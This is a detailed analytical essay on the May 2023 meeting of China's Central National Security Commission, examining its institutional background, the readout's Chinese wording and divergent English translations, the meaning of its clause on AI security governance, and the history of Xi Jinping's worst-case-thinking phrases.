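# The May 2023 meeting of China's Central National Security Commission and its line on AI security governance

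## The commission and its place in Chinese security policy

On 30 May 2023 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission (CNSC), the party body that coordinates national security policy across party and state. It was the commission's first announced meeting since the party's 20th Congress in October 2022. The meeting was closed, and almost everything outsiders know about it comes from the readout, a short official summary that the state news agency Xinhua published afterwards.

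Two instructions to officials in the readout caught attention abroad. The first was to prepare for worst-case and extreme-case scenarios. The second, further down in a list of tasks, was to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", in the wording of Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). Security governance (*anquan zhili*) is the official term for managing a field's risks through rules, supervision and institutions.

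The readout's only mention of AI is that clause, which specifies no danger, agency or measure. The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", so it could refer to hackers, accidents, dissent or systems that escape control. The context doesn't settle the meaning. The same sentence starts with political security, which means keeping the party in power, and the warning about extreme scenarios appears a few paragraphs earlier. Readers have therefore variously interpreted the clause as alarm about AI, tighter political control, part of preparing for conflict, or routine continuity. *China's Xi Jinping calls for greater state control of AI*, a press report that RNA News reposted, combined the clause with that warning and presented oversight of AI as part of countering "dangerous storms". Whether that is fair depends a good deal on what sort of body the commission is and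 what its readouts are for.

### From an abandoned proposal to a commission

The idea of a Chinese national security council goes back to 1997, when Jiang Zemin, then party leader, visited the United States and took an interest in the US National Security Council. A proposal for a Chinese version failed because leaders feared that anyone who ran both the new body and the Central Military Commission would hold too much power. Two years later, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the security agencies took so long to collect the facts and get them to the leadership that the proposal was revived. Even then, the party only set up a Central National Security Leading Group, in 2000, which was in practice the existing foreign affairs leading group under a second name. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, told a congressional commission that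 this outcome reflected resistance to anything more ambitious, and that the group met ad hoc and had no permanent staff (Wuthnow 2022, *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era*).

The Central Committee approved the stronger body at a plenum in November 2013, a year after Xi took over the party. Lanzhou University's *习近平总书记关于坚持总体国家安全观重要论述摘编* (2025), a study reader of Xi's statements on security, includes his explanation to the plenum. Xi said that China was under pressure to protect its sovereignty and interests abroad and its political security and social stability at home, and that its existing security institutions were inadequate. He said the country needed a strong platform to coordinate the work.

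Outside specialists mostly accepted the diagnosis. In *Xi Jinping 'Big Power Diplomacy' and China's Central National Security Commission (CNSC)*, Hu (2016) listed inefficiency, poor coordination and information sharing, and weak accountability among decision makers. When Beijing announced the commission, Wuthnow (2013), in *Decoding China's New "National Security Commission"*, expected it to reduce "stove-piping", where agencies pass information up their own chain of command but not to each other. Two Taiwanese officers, Li Longzhuang and He Yingxian (2014), in *從中共十八大三中全會設立「國家安全委員會」探討其國安體制的發展*, judged the old leading group inadequate even though it already had members from the party, the government, the military and the intelligence services.

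On 24 January 2014 the Politburo put the commission in charge of making and coordinating national security decisions. The commission would answer to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the small group of men who lead the party. Xi would chair it, and his deputies would be Li Keqiang, the premier, and Zhang Dejiang, the head of the legislature. The commission first met on 15 April 2014.

Scholars disagreed early on about whether the commission would focus on domestic or foreign affairs. The plenum had mentioned it in a passage on social governance, which suggested policing and stability at home. Wuthnow (2017), in *China's New "Black Box"*, disputed the common view and expected the commission to play a major role in external affairs too. In *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (2023), Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin,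 found from Chinese media and government reports that the commission had dealt mainly with domestic security in its first years, and had taken up foreign policy especially where events abroad might unsettle the regime. This matters a good deal for the AI clause, because a purely domestic body would probably have been concerned with online content and social stability, while one that also handles foreign affairs could just as well have been thinking of American technology.

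### Members, branches and secrecy

The May 2023 readout names Xi as chair and, as his deputies, Premier Li Qiang, legislature head Zhao Leji, and Cai Qi, who runs the party's General Office, the leadership's secretariat. All three deputies sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Greitens observed that the number of deputies had apparently risen from two to three.

The addition of a third deputy may mean less than it seems to, because Cai appears to hold an existing job that has risen in rank. Earlier heads of the General Office had also run the commission's own office. In August 2023 Greitens could not yet tell whether Cai did, but later listings name Cai as its director. Cai had also worked there from 2014 to 2016. When Wuthnow testified in January 2022, the director was Ding Xuexiang, who was then on the Politburo but not its Standing Committee. Wuthnow suggested that a director of Standing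 Committee rank would have more authority to make civilian and military agencies work together.

The commission has branches at every level of the party hierarchy below the centre, down to the county. The local party secretary leads each one and the party office staffs it. Wuthnow found that these local commissions meet two or three times a year to review decisions from above, hear reports and discuss matters as varied as food security and public health. By May 2023 the network covered nearly the whole country, according to the Chinese readout, which Hebei Vocational College of Rail Transportation reprinted for its staff as *加快推进国家安全体系和能力现代化 以新安全格局保障新发展格局* (2023). A phrase in a CNSC readout therefore has a large and attentive audience inside the party, including county secretaries who have to act on it or at least appear to.

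Much less is public about the central commission itself. The party has never released its full membership, internal structure, staffing or decision-making process. Its powers are also vague. Wuthnow noted that its standing is undefined in relation to both the Central Military Commission and the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police and the intelligence service. He offered two possible explanations without choosing between them. Xi may have wanted the bodies' powers to overlap so that no colleague could gather too much power, or he may have left older arrangements alone in 2013 to win support for the new body.

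Even the number of meetings is uncertain. Wuthnow counted two publicised meetings by January 2022, in April 2014 and April 2018, but said the real number was higher, because local branches sometimes report central decisions that no national newspaper has mentioned. Some lists include another meeting in the spring of 2020. The opening chapter of the Lanzhou reader, which sets out the doctrine in Xi's words, quotes only the commission's meetings of 2014, 2018 and 2023. The safest count is three meetings with a full public readout up to May 2023, and a larger number, perhaps much larger, without one. Each of the three was the commission's first under a newly elected Central Committee (in 2014, its first ever), when the leadership sets out its programme for the term. The commission's public readouts are therefore occasional statements of general direction and are unlikely to show how it reacted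 to recent events.

### The Comprehensive National Security Concept

At the first meeting Xi introduced the doctrine that the commission exists to carry out, the Comprehensive National Security Concept. Translators also render "Comprehensive" as "holistic" or "overall". According to the official English text of the speech, Xi (2025), in *A Holistic Approach to National Security*, the security of the people is the goal, political security the fundamental task and economic security the foundation. Military, cultural and public security are the means, and China promotes international security alongside them. Xi then named eleven fields that a single security system should cover: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security.

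The original eleven items did not include AI, but the list has since grown. A September 2021 version in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had eighteen items, with artificial intelligence between the polar regions and overseas interests. Manoj Kewalramani, who studies China at the Takshashila Institution in India, quotes this version in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed* now puts the number at twenty.

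Official doctrine already treated AI as a security matter twenty months before the May 2023 meeting. But the list also includes the deep sea, so a place on it is weak evidence that AI was a priority. Greitens mentions Chinese scholars who have begun to write about the danger of treating too many issues as security issues.

The doctrine has shaped legislation. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*, Li Shishi (2015) told the legislature that the draft of a new National Security Law would put the concept into effect and was needed because existing laws lagged far behind the threats. Kewalramani finds that security has since become the main motive for revising old laws and drafting new ones. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 review of the concept's first ten years, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin counted the 2020 Hong Kong security law and the expansion of security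 legislation and education among its achievements.

Political security ranks above every other field in the doctrine. It covers the rule of the party, the socialist system and official ideology, and Greitens translates it as regime security. In a May 2019 speech to police chiefs, excerpted in the Lanzhou reader, Xi said that defending political security means defending the party's long-term hold on power, the state it runs, the socialist system and the authority of the constitution. He called this the lifeline of party and country and a bottom line that no one may move. *Beijing's National Security Strategy After the 20th Communist Party Congress* (2023), a seminar notice from the Singapore institute RSIS, describes a leadership that sees domestic stability under growing threat from "hostile forces" at home and abroad. Political security keeps its rank in the State Council Information Office's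 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), which gives its priority a separate heading.

People's security is the stated goal and political security the fundamental task. Officials do not admit that the two could conflict, though an outsider can easily think of ways they might. *习近平:全面贯彻落实总体国家安全观 开创新时代国家安全工作新局面* (2018), China Daily's bilingual account of the April 2018 meeting, reports Xi calling for the "integration" of the two with the national interest. Political security is always a background concern for AI because it includes official ideology, and a technology that writes text for millions of people bears on ideology. A political reading of the AI clause is therefore plausible, but it isn't the only one, because the doctrine also covers purely technical failure.

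The doctrine also pairs security with development. In 2014 Xi said that development is the foundation of security, that security is a precondition of development, and that both deserved equal attention. By March 2023 his wording favored security. Greitens quotes him telling the legislature that "security is the foundation of development and stability is the prerequisite for prosperity". She reads this as a gradual move away from putting growth first, and cites the pressure on foreign firms that spring, which the Ministry of State Security reportedly led in place of the economic regulators. The shift is real but easy to overstate, because Xi had told provincial officials as early as January 2016 that nothing is possible without security and stability, and no leader has dropped development from the pair.

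Lower-level officials have to work out the balance themselves. Kewalramani describes ministries and provinces interpreting the concept according to their own circumstances and interests, which causes many abrupt swings in policy, and gives the 2021 electricity crisis as an example. This pairing is a reason to doubt that the AI clause is an order to slow AI down, because in Chinese official language a call for more security in a field normally assumes that the field will keep growing.

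### Readouts and set phrases as evidence

A CNSC readout typically gives the date, the chair and the deputies, a few sentences of praise for past work, an assessment of the situation, a list of tasks, and the titles of some of the documents adopted. The May 2023 readout also records that the commission's other members attended and that heads of party and state departments sat in, without naming them. It omits the full text of Xi's speech, the discussion, and the contents of the documents.

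Because they have so little information, analysts compare wording. Chinese officials repeat set phrases (*tifa*) word for word across speeches, documents and newspapers, so when a phrase appears, changes or vanishes, it usually reflects a decision. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*, a translation from a Washington think tank, similarly introduces Politburo study sessions as events that can signal which issues the leadership considers important. A CNSC readout supports a similarly modest claim about the leadership's priorities.

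In May 2023 Xi called for a "new security pattern" to safeguard China's "new development pattern", a set of policies meant to make the economy more self-sufficient. The Chinese uses the same word, *geju*, in both phrases. Xinhua's English version has "pattern" for development and "architecture" for security, and Greitens could find no reason for the difference. The whole formula had already appeared in Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, and Tsinghua University (2023) quoted it on cards produced in April 2023 for National Security Education Day. Greitens traces the phrase back to November 2021, when the Politburo approved a National Security Strategy for 2021–25 and called for faster construction of a "new national security pattern". The phrase is one of the few public clues to the contents of that strategy, which is secret, and its return in 2023 suggests that the commission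 was carrying out an existing plan.

The congress report briefly mentioned risk monitoring and security education, and seven months later the commission adopted a document on each. Greitens concludes that such remarks are more than rhetoric and serve as a roadmap for policy. The evidence for this is good on those two topics but weaker on AI, because the readout lists no document on the subject. However, the Chinese text ends its list of adopted documents with "and others", so the commission may have adopted an AI document that the readout left out.

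The commission's earlier public readout, from April 2018, also put political security first in its list of tasks but did not mention AI. Comparing it with the May 2023 readout shows that AI entered the commission's published priorities at some point in those five years. The leaders' concern may predate the 2023 meeting, since the *People's Daily* had already included AI in its list of security fields in 2021. The comparison cannot date that concern more precisely or tie it to a particular event.

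Nobody outside the meeting can tell who put AI on the list, whether the members discussed it at length or approved it unread, or which risks they had in mind. A county party secretary could not have learned from the readout what "security governance" of AI required locally, and would have had to wait for the ministries to write the rules.

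## The text of the readout and its English versions

Most foreign readers saw the readout in an English summary that CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, timestamped 21:58 on the evening of the meeting. The Chinese text that Xinhua issued the same day has eight short paragraphs and fewer than a thousand characters, sixteen of which make up the AI clause. Bishop (2023), in *National Security Commission meets; Politburo study session on education*, an issue of the China newsletter Sinocism, called the original "longer and more interesting than the English summary" and gave subscribers a full translation. The summary omits some material directly relevant to the AI clause.

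### The Chinese text, paragraph by paragraph

The readout attributes remarks to Xi only in its first paragraph, where Xinhua condenses his "important speech" into one sentence. According to this summary, officials must carry out the spirit of the 20th Party Congress, understand how complex and grave the security situation is, get the major security issues right, modernise the national security system and its capabilities faster, protect the new development pattern with the new security pattern, and break new ground in their work. The headline repeats two of these phrases. The summary of his speech mentions neither AI nor extreme scenarios.

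After a line on the deputies, the speaker changes to "the meeting" (*huiyi*). From the third paragraph on, the readout attributes its statements of policy to the meeting, alternating between "points out" and "stresses". The third paragraph praises the commission for keeping up its "fighting spirit", improving the laws, strategies and policies in its field, and getting the coordination of security work running effectively.

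In more alarming language, the readout then says that the complexity and difficulty of China's national security problems have "markedly increased" (*mingxian jiada*). It says people on the "national security front" should be confident of victory and appreciate their own strengths. They must also hold to bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*), which means planning from the worst outcome the country must avoid or endure, and to extreme-case thinking (*jixian siwei*), where *jixian* is the ordinary word for a limit. They should prepare for a major test of high winds and rough waves, or even stormy seas. The rest of the paragraph is much drier and says the security system should serve "real combat and practical use" (*shizhan shiyong*), with more attention to coordination, legal thinking, "technology empowerment" (*keji funeng*) and grassroots work.

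According to the fifth paragraph, China should shape a favourable external environment, keep its opening to the world secure, and deeply integrate development and security. It should also reform how it protects national security, including through new theory, a better distribution of forces and, again, technology empowerment. Officials should use real-time monitoring and timely warning to get better at handling "complexes" of security risks, presumably risks that combine and reinforce one another.

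Only then, in the sixth paragraph, does AI appear. National security work must carry out the decisions of the 20th Party Congress, and officials must do solid work on five tasks:

1. safeguarding political security
2. raising the level of security governance of network data and AI (or of networks, data and AI)
3. speeding up construction of a national security risk monitoring and early-warning system
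4. advancing the rule of law in national security
5. strengthening national security education

The list ends with *deng* (等), roughly "and so on", so the five may not be the whole programme. The two remaining paragraphs cover the documents the commission adopted and the attendance. The attendance line mentions "standing members" as well as members, so the commission has an inner tier, but the readout names only the chair and deputies.

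Press reports that tied AI oversight to the "dangerous storms" therefore joined two passages that are separate in the Chinese text. The storm sentence concerns the attitude of security officials in general. The AI clause comes two paragraphs later, after a new "the meeting stressed", and its stated reason is the congress and its decisions. The difficult situation described in the fourth paragraph can fairly be read as the reason for all five tasks that follow, but that reading explains national security education as much as it explains AI.

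The order of the tasks is also weaker evidence of their priority than it looks. Official lists tend to put the most important item first, and political security's place at the top fits its rank in the doctrine. Second place might suggest that AI, or the larger digital field it belongs to, outranked the three tasks below it. But the commission adopted documents on the third and fifth tasks, early warning and education, and the readout mentions none on AI, so the commission was further along with those two tasks.

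Xinhua's English summary drops both mentions of technology empowerment. The Chinese word, *funeng*, is a fashionable business term for giving someone new capabilities, in this case the security agencies. The second mention comes just before the sentence on real-time monitoring, a task for which an agency would probably want AI. The readout doesn't name AI in that passage, so this is a guess. Still, the commission plainly regarded technology as a tool of security work as well as something to govern. Its two calls for more technology make it hard to read the AI clause as simple suspicion of a new technology.

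### Xi's words and the meeting's words

Many reports attributed the whole readout to Xi. CNN (2023) introduced the passage on complexity and stormy seas with "Xi said". *Xi Calls China's National Security Situation Complex and Grave* (2023), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, also attributed the remark about complexity to him, citing the state broadcaster CCTV. Xinhua's text, however, attributes both the worst-case sentence and the AI clause to "the meeting".

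Party editors seem to have taken the distinction seriously. In December 2023 the party's study platform, Xuexi Qiangguo, published a compilation of Xi's statements on security from that year, which a college in Hunan reprinted for its party committee. For 30 May, the compilation includes only the sentence from the opening paragraph, labelled as Xi's speech to the commission. It omits the worst-case line and the AI line. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions, since the compilation includes Xi's instructions after a gas explosion at a barbecue restaurant.

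None of the compilation's excerpts, which run from January to November 2023, mentions AI. The omission reflects the compilers' selection more than Xi's own remarks, since he did speak about AI that year. The same college booklet reprints his November speech in San Francisco, which lists AI among the subjects for dialogue with the United States. But the compilers had a year of Xi's remarks on security to choose from, and they didn't treat the AI clause as one of them.

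This supports only limited conclusions. *2023 年 6 月份学习内容* (2023), a university's list of study materials for June, places the commission's meeting under the "spirit" of Xi's important speech. Staff using the list would have taken the entire readout as guidance from Xi. The readout did carry his authority, because he chaired the meeting and Xinhua would not have published a summary that he opposed.

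After the commission's 2018 meeting, the party published the main points of Xi's speech, which are available in English in China Daily's *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021). The 2023 readout includes only one sentence of his speech, which is too little to show whether he raised AI himself. It therefore supports the claim that a meeting Xi chaired put AI on its list of tasks, but not the claim that Xi warned security officials about AI.

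### How to parse the AI clause

The Chinese clause is 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, literally "raise network data artificial intelligence security governance level". No punctuation or conjunction separates "network", "data" and "artificial intelligence", so the reader has to decide how to group them.

On one reading, the first two belong together, and the clause covers "network data" and AI. "Network data" (*wangluo shuju*) is a legal term, which China's Cybersecurity Law, adopted in 2016, defines as electronic data collected, stored, transmitted, processed or produced through networks. Xinhua's translators chose this reading with "internet data and artificial intelligence", and the press report on RNA News has "network data and artificial intelligence".

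On the other reading, networks, data and AI are three separate fields. Each noun combines with *anquan* to name an established field, and China has separate laws for cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and data security (*shuju anquan*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, divides the fields this way in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI security governance. Its preface compares AI security with "traditional" network security and data security, and finds that AI has more varied sources of risk and less mature defences, and is harder to test. The report shows that the three-way division is natural to Chinese specialists, but it came out more than two and a half years after the meeting, so it can't prove what the drafters had in mind.

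Chinese has a special comma (、) for separating the items in a list, which would normally show whether "network data" is one item or two. The drafters had already used it between the five tasks, and using it again inside the second would have made it hard to see where each task ended. That may be the only reason they left it out, in which case its absence is not evidence that "network data" is a single item. The three-field reading seems slightly more likely, but not by enough to call the official English wrong.

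The choice affects how far the clause treats AI as a field of its own. If the fields are network data and AI, then AI is paired with one closely related field, and an official might think first of the data that goes into AI systems and leaks out of them. If network and data are separate fields, the commission has given AI security the same standing as two others that already have their own laws. On both readings, AI is listed last and shares its task with at least one other field.

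"AI security governance" could in principle also mean governing security with the help of AI, because Chinese compounds often leave the relation between nouns unstated, but none of the English versions uses that meaning. The document mentions technology empowerment twice, so the reading isn't absurd. However, "network" and "data" are clearly things to be governed here, and it would be odd for the third noun in the row to have a different role.

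Officials are to "raise the level" of governance in this field, whereas they are to "speed up construction" of the early-warning system. "Raise the level" implies that governance already exists and could be better. It is also a stock phrase. Xi had used nearly the same words in February and March 2023, according to the Xuexi Qiangguo compilation, when he called for raising the level of "public *anquan* governance", a field that covers industrial accidents and natural disasters. The AI clause seems to reuse this phrase with new nouns, which would be unexpected in an emergency order.

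### Security or safety

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security", which usually means protection against people who intend harm, or "safety", which means protection against accidents and malfunctions. An English translator has to choose between them, but a Chinese drafter may never have considered which one was meant.

Official translators render *anquan* sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should develop in a direction that is *youyi, anquan, gongping*. Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), has "beneficial, safe and fair". The bilingual edition of the government's white paper on national security, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), uses both nouns in a single sentence, where the goal is the "safety of the people"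 and the fundamental task is "political security". The Chinese has *anquan* in both places. Xinhua's English summary of the white paper, also titled *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), has "the people's security" instead.

The context gives good reason for the usual translation, "security", in the AI clause. The commission is a national security body, the first task on the list is political security, and English speakers routinely pair the other nouns in the clause with "security". The context is weaker evidence that the commission excluded accidents or loss of control.

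Many entries in the Xuexi Qiangguo compilation on the Comprehensive National Security Concept concern the army, the borders, terrorism and the security of the regime. Others cover the collapse of an open-cast mine in Inner Mongolia, a fishing boat that capsized in the Indian Ocean, and food inspection in markets before the Spring Festival. Because the compilation includes accidents and food safety under national security, the fact that the AI clause comes from a national security commission doesn't by itself show that it is limited to hostile actors.

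Associated Press' widely read *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI*, made the safety reading look much stronger than it is. Citing the *Beijing Youth Daily*, it says the meeting reinforced the need to "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". That line is not in the readout. If the commission had said it, there would be little left to dispute, because controllability is a safety idea. The wording closely matches what Xi told a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, and the newspaper was probably quoting that older remark as background.

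"Security governance" remains the best English for the clause, as long as nobody leans on the first word.

### The adopted documents

The full titles of the two documents named in the readout are *Opinions on Accelerating the Construction of a National Security Risk Monitoring and Early-Warning System* and *Opinions on Comprehensively Strengthening National Security Education*. In Chinese government, "opinions" (*yijian*) is the usual name for a guidance document that lower levels are supposed to follow, though the word sounds tentative in English.

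The early-warning document's title doesn't mention AI, but the document could have, since a system for detecting security risks might well include digital ones. That night, Chinese observers told the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, that the system would cover fields such as financial, energy and military security. They didn't mention AI, but they gave those fields only as examples.

After the two titles, the readout again has *deng*, followed by the word for "documents". Chinese writers sometimes use *deng* to close a complete list, but then they usually add the total, as in "Beijing, Shanghai *deng* two cities". The readout gives no total, so the natural translation is "documents including", and the commission probably adopted at least one more document. The list has five tasks and only two have a named document, so the other document could be about one of several subjects, and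 political security would be at least as good a guess as AI.

Xinhua's English summary omits this. It reports that the commission adopted "a document" on early warning and "another one" on public communication, so a reader would reasonably conclude that there were two. "Public communication" is also an odd translation of *jiaoyu*, which means "education". The *Global Times* article, which otherwise copies Xinhua's wording, goes on to discuss school textbooks.

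### Three English versions

At least three English accounts of the readout circulated in the days after the meeting. The first is Xinhua's summary. The second, which is fuller and more dramatic, appears in quotations by Western and Indian news agencies. *China facing more complex security challenges* (2023), from the Press Trust of India (PTI), has the longest extracts. The third is *Xi highlights key national security tasks*, from Newsgd, an English-language news site in Guangdong.

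| Chinese, literally | Xinhua's English summary | Second version (Associated Press, PTI) | Newsgd |
|---|---|---|---|
| complexity and difficulty have "markedly increased" | "considerably more complex and much more difficult to be resolved" | "increased dramatically" | "increasingly complicated and arduous" |
| bottom-line thinking and extreme-case thinking | "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" | "worst-case and extreme scenarios" | "worst-case and extreme scenarios" |
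| "real combat and practical use" | absent | "prepared for actual combat" (PTI) | absent |
| technology empowerment | absent | not in the extracts | "leveraging technologies" |
| document on national security education | "public communication" | "extensive public education" (PTI) | not named |
| two documents "and others" | two documents | "Documents including" (PTI) | "documents including" |

The English summaries in Chinese media distort the AI clause most through what they omit, and they support opposite readings of it. Xinhua's English version puts the first two of the five tasks, political security and AI, in one sentence, gives early warning its own sentence, and omits the rule of law and education. This makes AI look much more like a branch of political control than it does in the Chinese text, where it is one of five rather different tasks. Newsgd's article omits political security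 and places AI between early warning and education, so the clause reads like routine administration.

"Increased dramatically" is probably too strong, since *mingxian* means "clearly" or "noticeably". Chinascope, a translation site working from a Taiwanese agency's report, has the clumsy but faithful "obvious increase", while CNN and Caixin have "increased significantly", which is fine. The second version also refers to the "severity" of the problems, but the Chinese word, *jianju*, describes how hard a task is. Together, these choices turn an already serious statement that the work has become noticeably more complicated and difficult into one that the threats have become dramatically worse.

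PTI's translation, "actual combat", has a similar effect. Chinese officials use *shizhan* for war, but also for police operations and emergency drills, where it means real conditions rather than the classroom. In the readout it appears next to "practical" in a description of the security system China should build. It is not an order to prepare to fight, though some of those present may have had fighting in mind.

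The second version's origin is unclear. The Los Angeles Times text and PTI share a long passage word for word, including the awkward phrase "build up strategic self-confidence", and both credit Xinhua. PTI also has material on combat readiness and the adopted documents that the Associated Press report lacks, so it can't have come from that report alone. Both agencies presumably worked from a longer English text, which might have been another Xinhua item or someone else's translation of Xinhua's Chinese, still credited to Xinhua. The second version shares "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms" with Xinhua's summary, but this proves little because the phrase was already in the official English of Xi's 2022 congress report, and any professional translator could have reused it.

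The uncertainty matters little for the AI clause. The Associated Press quoted that clause in the exact wording of Xinhua's summary, but used the other version for the passage on complexity. PTI's story did not mention AI. The dramatic English and the AI clause therefore come from different texts, even where they appear a few lines apart in the same news report.

Translations also differ on the two kinds of thinking. CNN has "bottom-line thinking and worst-case-scenario thinking", and Bishop's translation is the same apart from the hyphens. Both use "worst-case scenario" for *jixian siwei*, the extreme-case phrase, but official English had long used it for *dixian siwei*, the bottom-line phrase. Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020), for example, translates *dixian siwei* as "worst-case scenario thinking" when it describes a January 2019 study session for senior officials.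 Anyone comparing only the English texts could conclude that the commission repeated in 2023 exactly what Xi had said in 2019, and miss that the 2023 readout used a second phrase alongside the first.

The Chinese wording rules out some claims. The commission didn't describe AI as an extreme scenario, and the AI clause doesn't include the word "risk", which appears in the next task. The wording is much weaker evidence of motive. The leadership could have approved those sixteen characters because it was alarmed by ChatGPT or because it was updating a list of digital policy areas. Determining which would require Xi's full speech or the unnamed documents or, failing those, a comparison with what the party had been saying about AI before May 2023.

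## Earlier speeches and documents: what was new in May 2023

The Politburo had given almost the same instruction on AI eighteen months before the commission met. On 18 November 2021 it called for faster improvement in "governance capabilities" for biosecurity, cyber security, data security and AI security, according to the translation in Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese policy. ChatGPT may have made AI a higher priority for the commission in May 2023, but the leaders were already concerned about AI security a year before OpenAI released it.

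Most of the worst-case passage is even older, though the phrase "extreme-case thinking" (*jixian siwei*) seems to be new at this level. The worst-case language and the AI language developed largely in separate documents. Before 2023 they appeared close together only once, in a speech Xi gave in January 2019.

### Bottom-line thinking

Xi has told officials to practise bottom-line thinking since at least 2014. Goodrich (2024), in *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*, quotes Xi asking them in 2014 to assess the situation at home and abroad and plan for all kinds of challenges, and counts more than half a dozen similar remarks between 2015 and 2019. *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), a bilingual glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, has the English heading "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". Its main example is economic and social reform within China.

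An English headline about Xi and worst-case scenarios could therefore have appeared in almost any year of his rule. The South China Morning Post ran a very similar one in January 2019, *Beijing tells cadres to prepare for the worst*. The article covered a four-day seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders on bottom-line thinking and major risks, held during the trade war with the United States. Analysts told the newspaper that the seminar reflected deep concern about volatility abroad.

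Xi's opening speech, available in both languages in CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, covered much more than the trade war. He discussed risks in politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the party itself. His examples included the housing market, "zombie" companies that survive only on credit, the political education of young people, food safety and corruption.

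Goodrich argues that observers at the time were wrong to read this speech as being about domestic economic risk, and that Xi was probably more worried about dangers from abroad. The speech only partly supports this. Xi gave three reasons for officials to stay alert: a turbulent international situation, a sensitive neighbourhood, and the arduous work of reform, development and stability. Goodrich quotes the first two but leaves out the third, which is domestic. Six of the seven fields are also mainly domestic, although foreign pressure could cause problems in several of them.

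Near the end of the speech, Xi listed the ways of thinking that officials should master: strategic, historical, dialectical, innovative, rule-of-law and bottom-line. He did not include extreme-case thinking. A long speech to most of the national leadership about preparing for the worst would have been the natural place for the phrase, so it was probably not yet part of his standard vocabulary.

### From extreme situations to extreme-case thinking

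Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on conflict and cooperation, has done the most detailed work on how this language changed. He traced a handful of phrases through official speeches, policy documents and party commentary from 2018 to early 2024 to examine whether China is building a "fortress economy", one able to keep running through foreign sanctions, broken supply chains or a long war. His paper is good evidence of when a phrase appeared, but weaker evidence of how much more common it became, because he did not measure how often leaders used it.

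The table lists the main steps. It follows Goodrich except for the January 2019 wording, which comes from the CSIS translation, and the January 2021 wording, which comes from Hunan Daily (2021), a provincial party newspaper.

| Date | Occasion | Worst-case wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Xi's early remarks on planning | bottom-line thinking |
| January 2019 | Seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders | bottom-line thinking; "black swans" and "gray rhinos" |
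| September 2019 | Speech to younger officials at the Central Party School | stormy seas that are hard to imagine |
| April 2020 | Party commission on the economy | extreme situations |
| October 2020 | Central Committee plenum | extreme situations |
| January 2021 | Another seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders | bottom-line thinking |
| April 2022 | Party commission on the economy | extreme situations |
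| October 2022 | Report to the 20th Party Congress | bottom-line thinking; high winds, rough waves and stormy seas |
| February 2023 | Politburo study session on the economy | violent storms and stormy seas |
| May 2023 | CNSC meeting | bottom-line thinking and extreme-case thinking; high winds, rough waves and stormy seas |

Goodrich dates the stormy-seas remark to January 2019, a week before the seminar, but the Xinhua report he cites has a web address dated 3 September 2019. This small correction means that the remark came after the big speech on bottom-line thinking.

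The phrase "extreme situations" (*jiduan qingkuang*) dates from the pandemic. In April 2020, with factories and shipping disrupted worldwide, Xi told the party's economic commission that China needed a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running normally in extreme situations, with at least one alternative source for important products. He also wanted foreign countries to depend more heavily on Chinese supply chains, so that China could retaliate if anyone cut off its supplies. By April 2022, two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he was applying the phrase to national infrastructure.

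The pandemic probably also gave Xi's older warnings more authority. In 2020, the Center for American Progress's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management* predicted that Xi would use these warnings to claim he had foreseen an event like COVID-19. According to Goodrich, Xi did something close to this in January 2021, when he told provincial officials that his earlier warnings about sixteen types of risk had been correct.

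*Jiduan qingkuang* (extreme situations) and *jixian siwei* (extreme-case thinking) are different concepts, although English translators tend to use "extreme" for both and Goodrich sometimes treats them as one. An extreme situation is a condition the economy has to survive, such as a blockade or a pandemic. Extreme-case thinking is a mental habit for officials, which Meng, in *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking Amidst Profound Changes*, defines as working a major problem through to its most extreme circumstances. By this definition, it differs from bottom-line thinking mostly in degree, since both begin with the worst that could happen.

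The October 2022 congress report says the party must keep to bottom-line thinking, stay alert to danger in times of peace, mend the roof before it rains, and prepare for a major test of high winds, rough waves and even stormy seas. The commission's May 2023 readout drops the two old sayings about preparing for trouble in good times and adds "extreme-case thinking" alongside bottom-line thinking. The Chinese wording about the storm is identical in both. The drafters may no longer have thought the times were good, or they may just have wanted a shorter sentence.

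The commission's May 2023 readout is the earliest known leadership text to contain the phrase *jixian siwei*. None of the earlier leadership statements in the table contains it. Goodrich writes that Xi had already used both *jixian siwei* and "bottom-line thinking" at the congress, but the passage he quotes from the congress report has only "bottom-line thinking".

The party often publishes Xi's speeches late, so he may have been using the phrase "extreme-case thinking" in closed meetings for some time before May 2023. His April 2020 remarks on extreme situations came out in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, at the end of October that year, and his October 2020 speech to the plenum appeared in August 2022. But lower officials follow the published versions, so the phrase was new to them.

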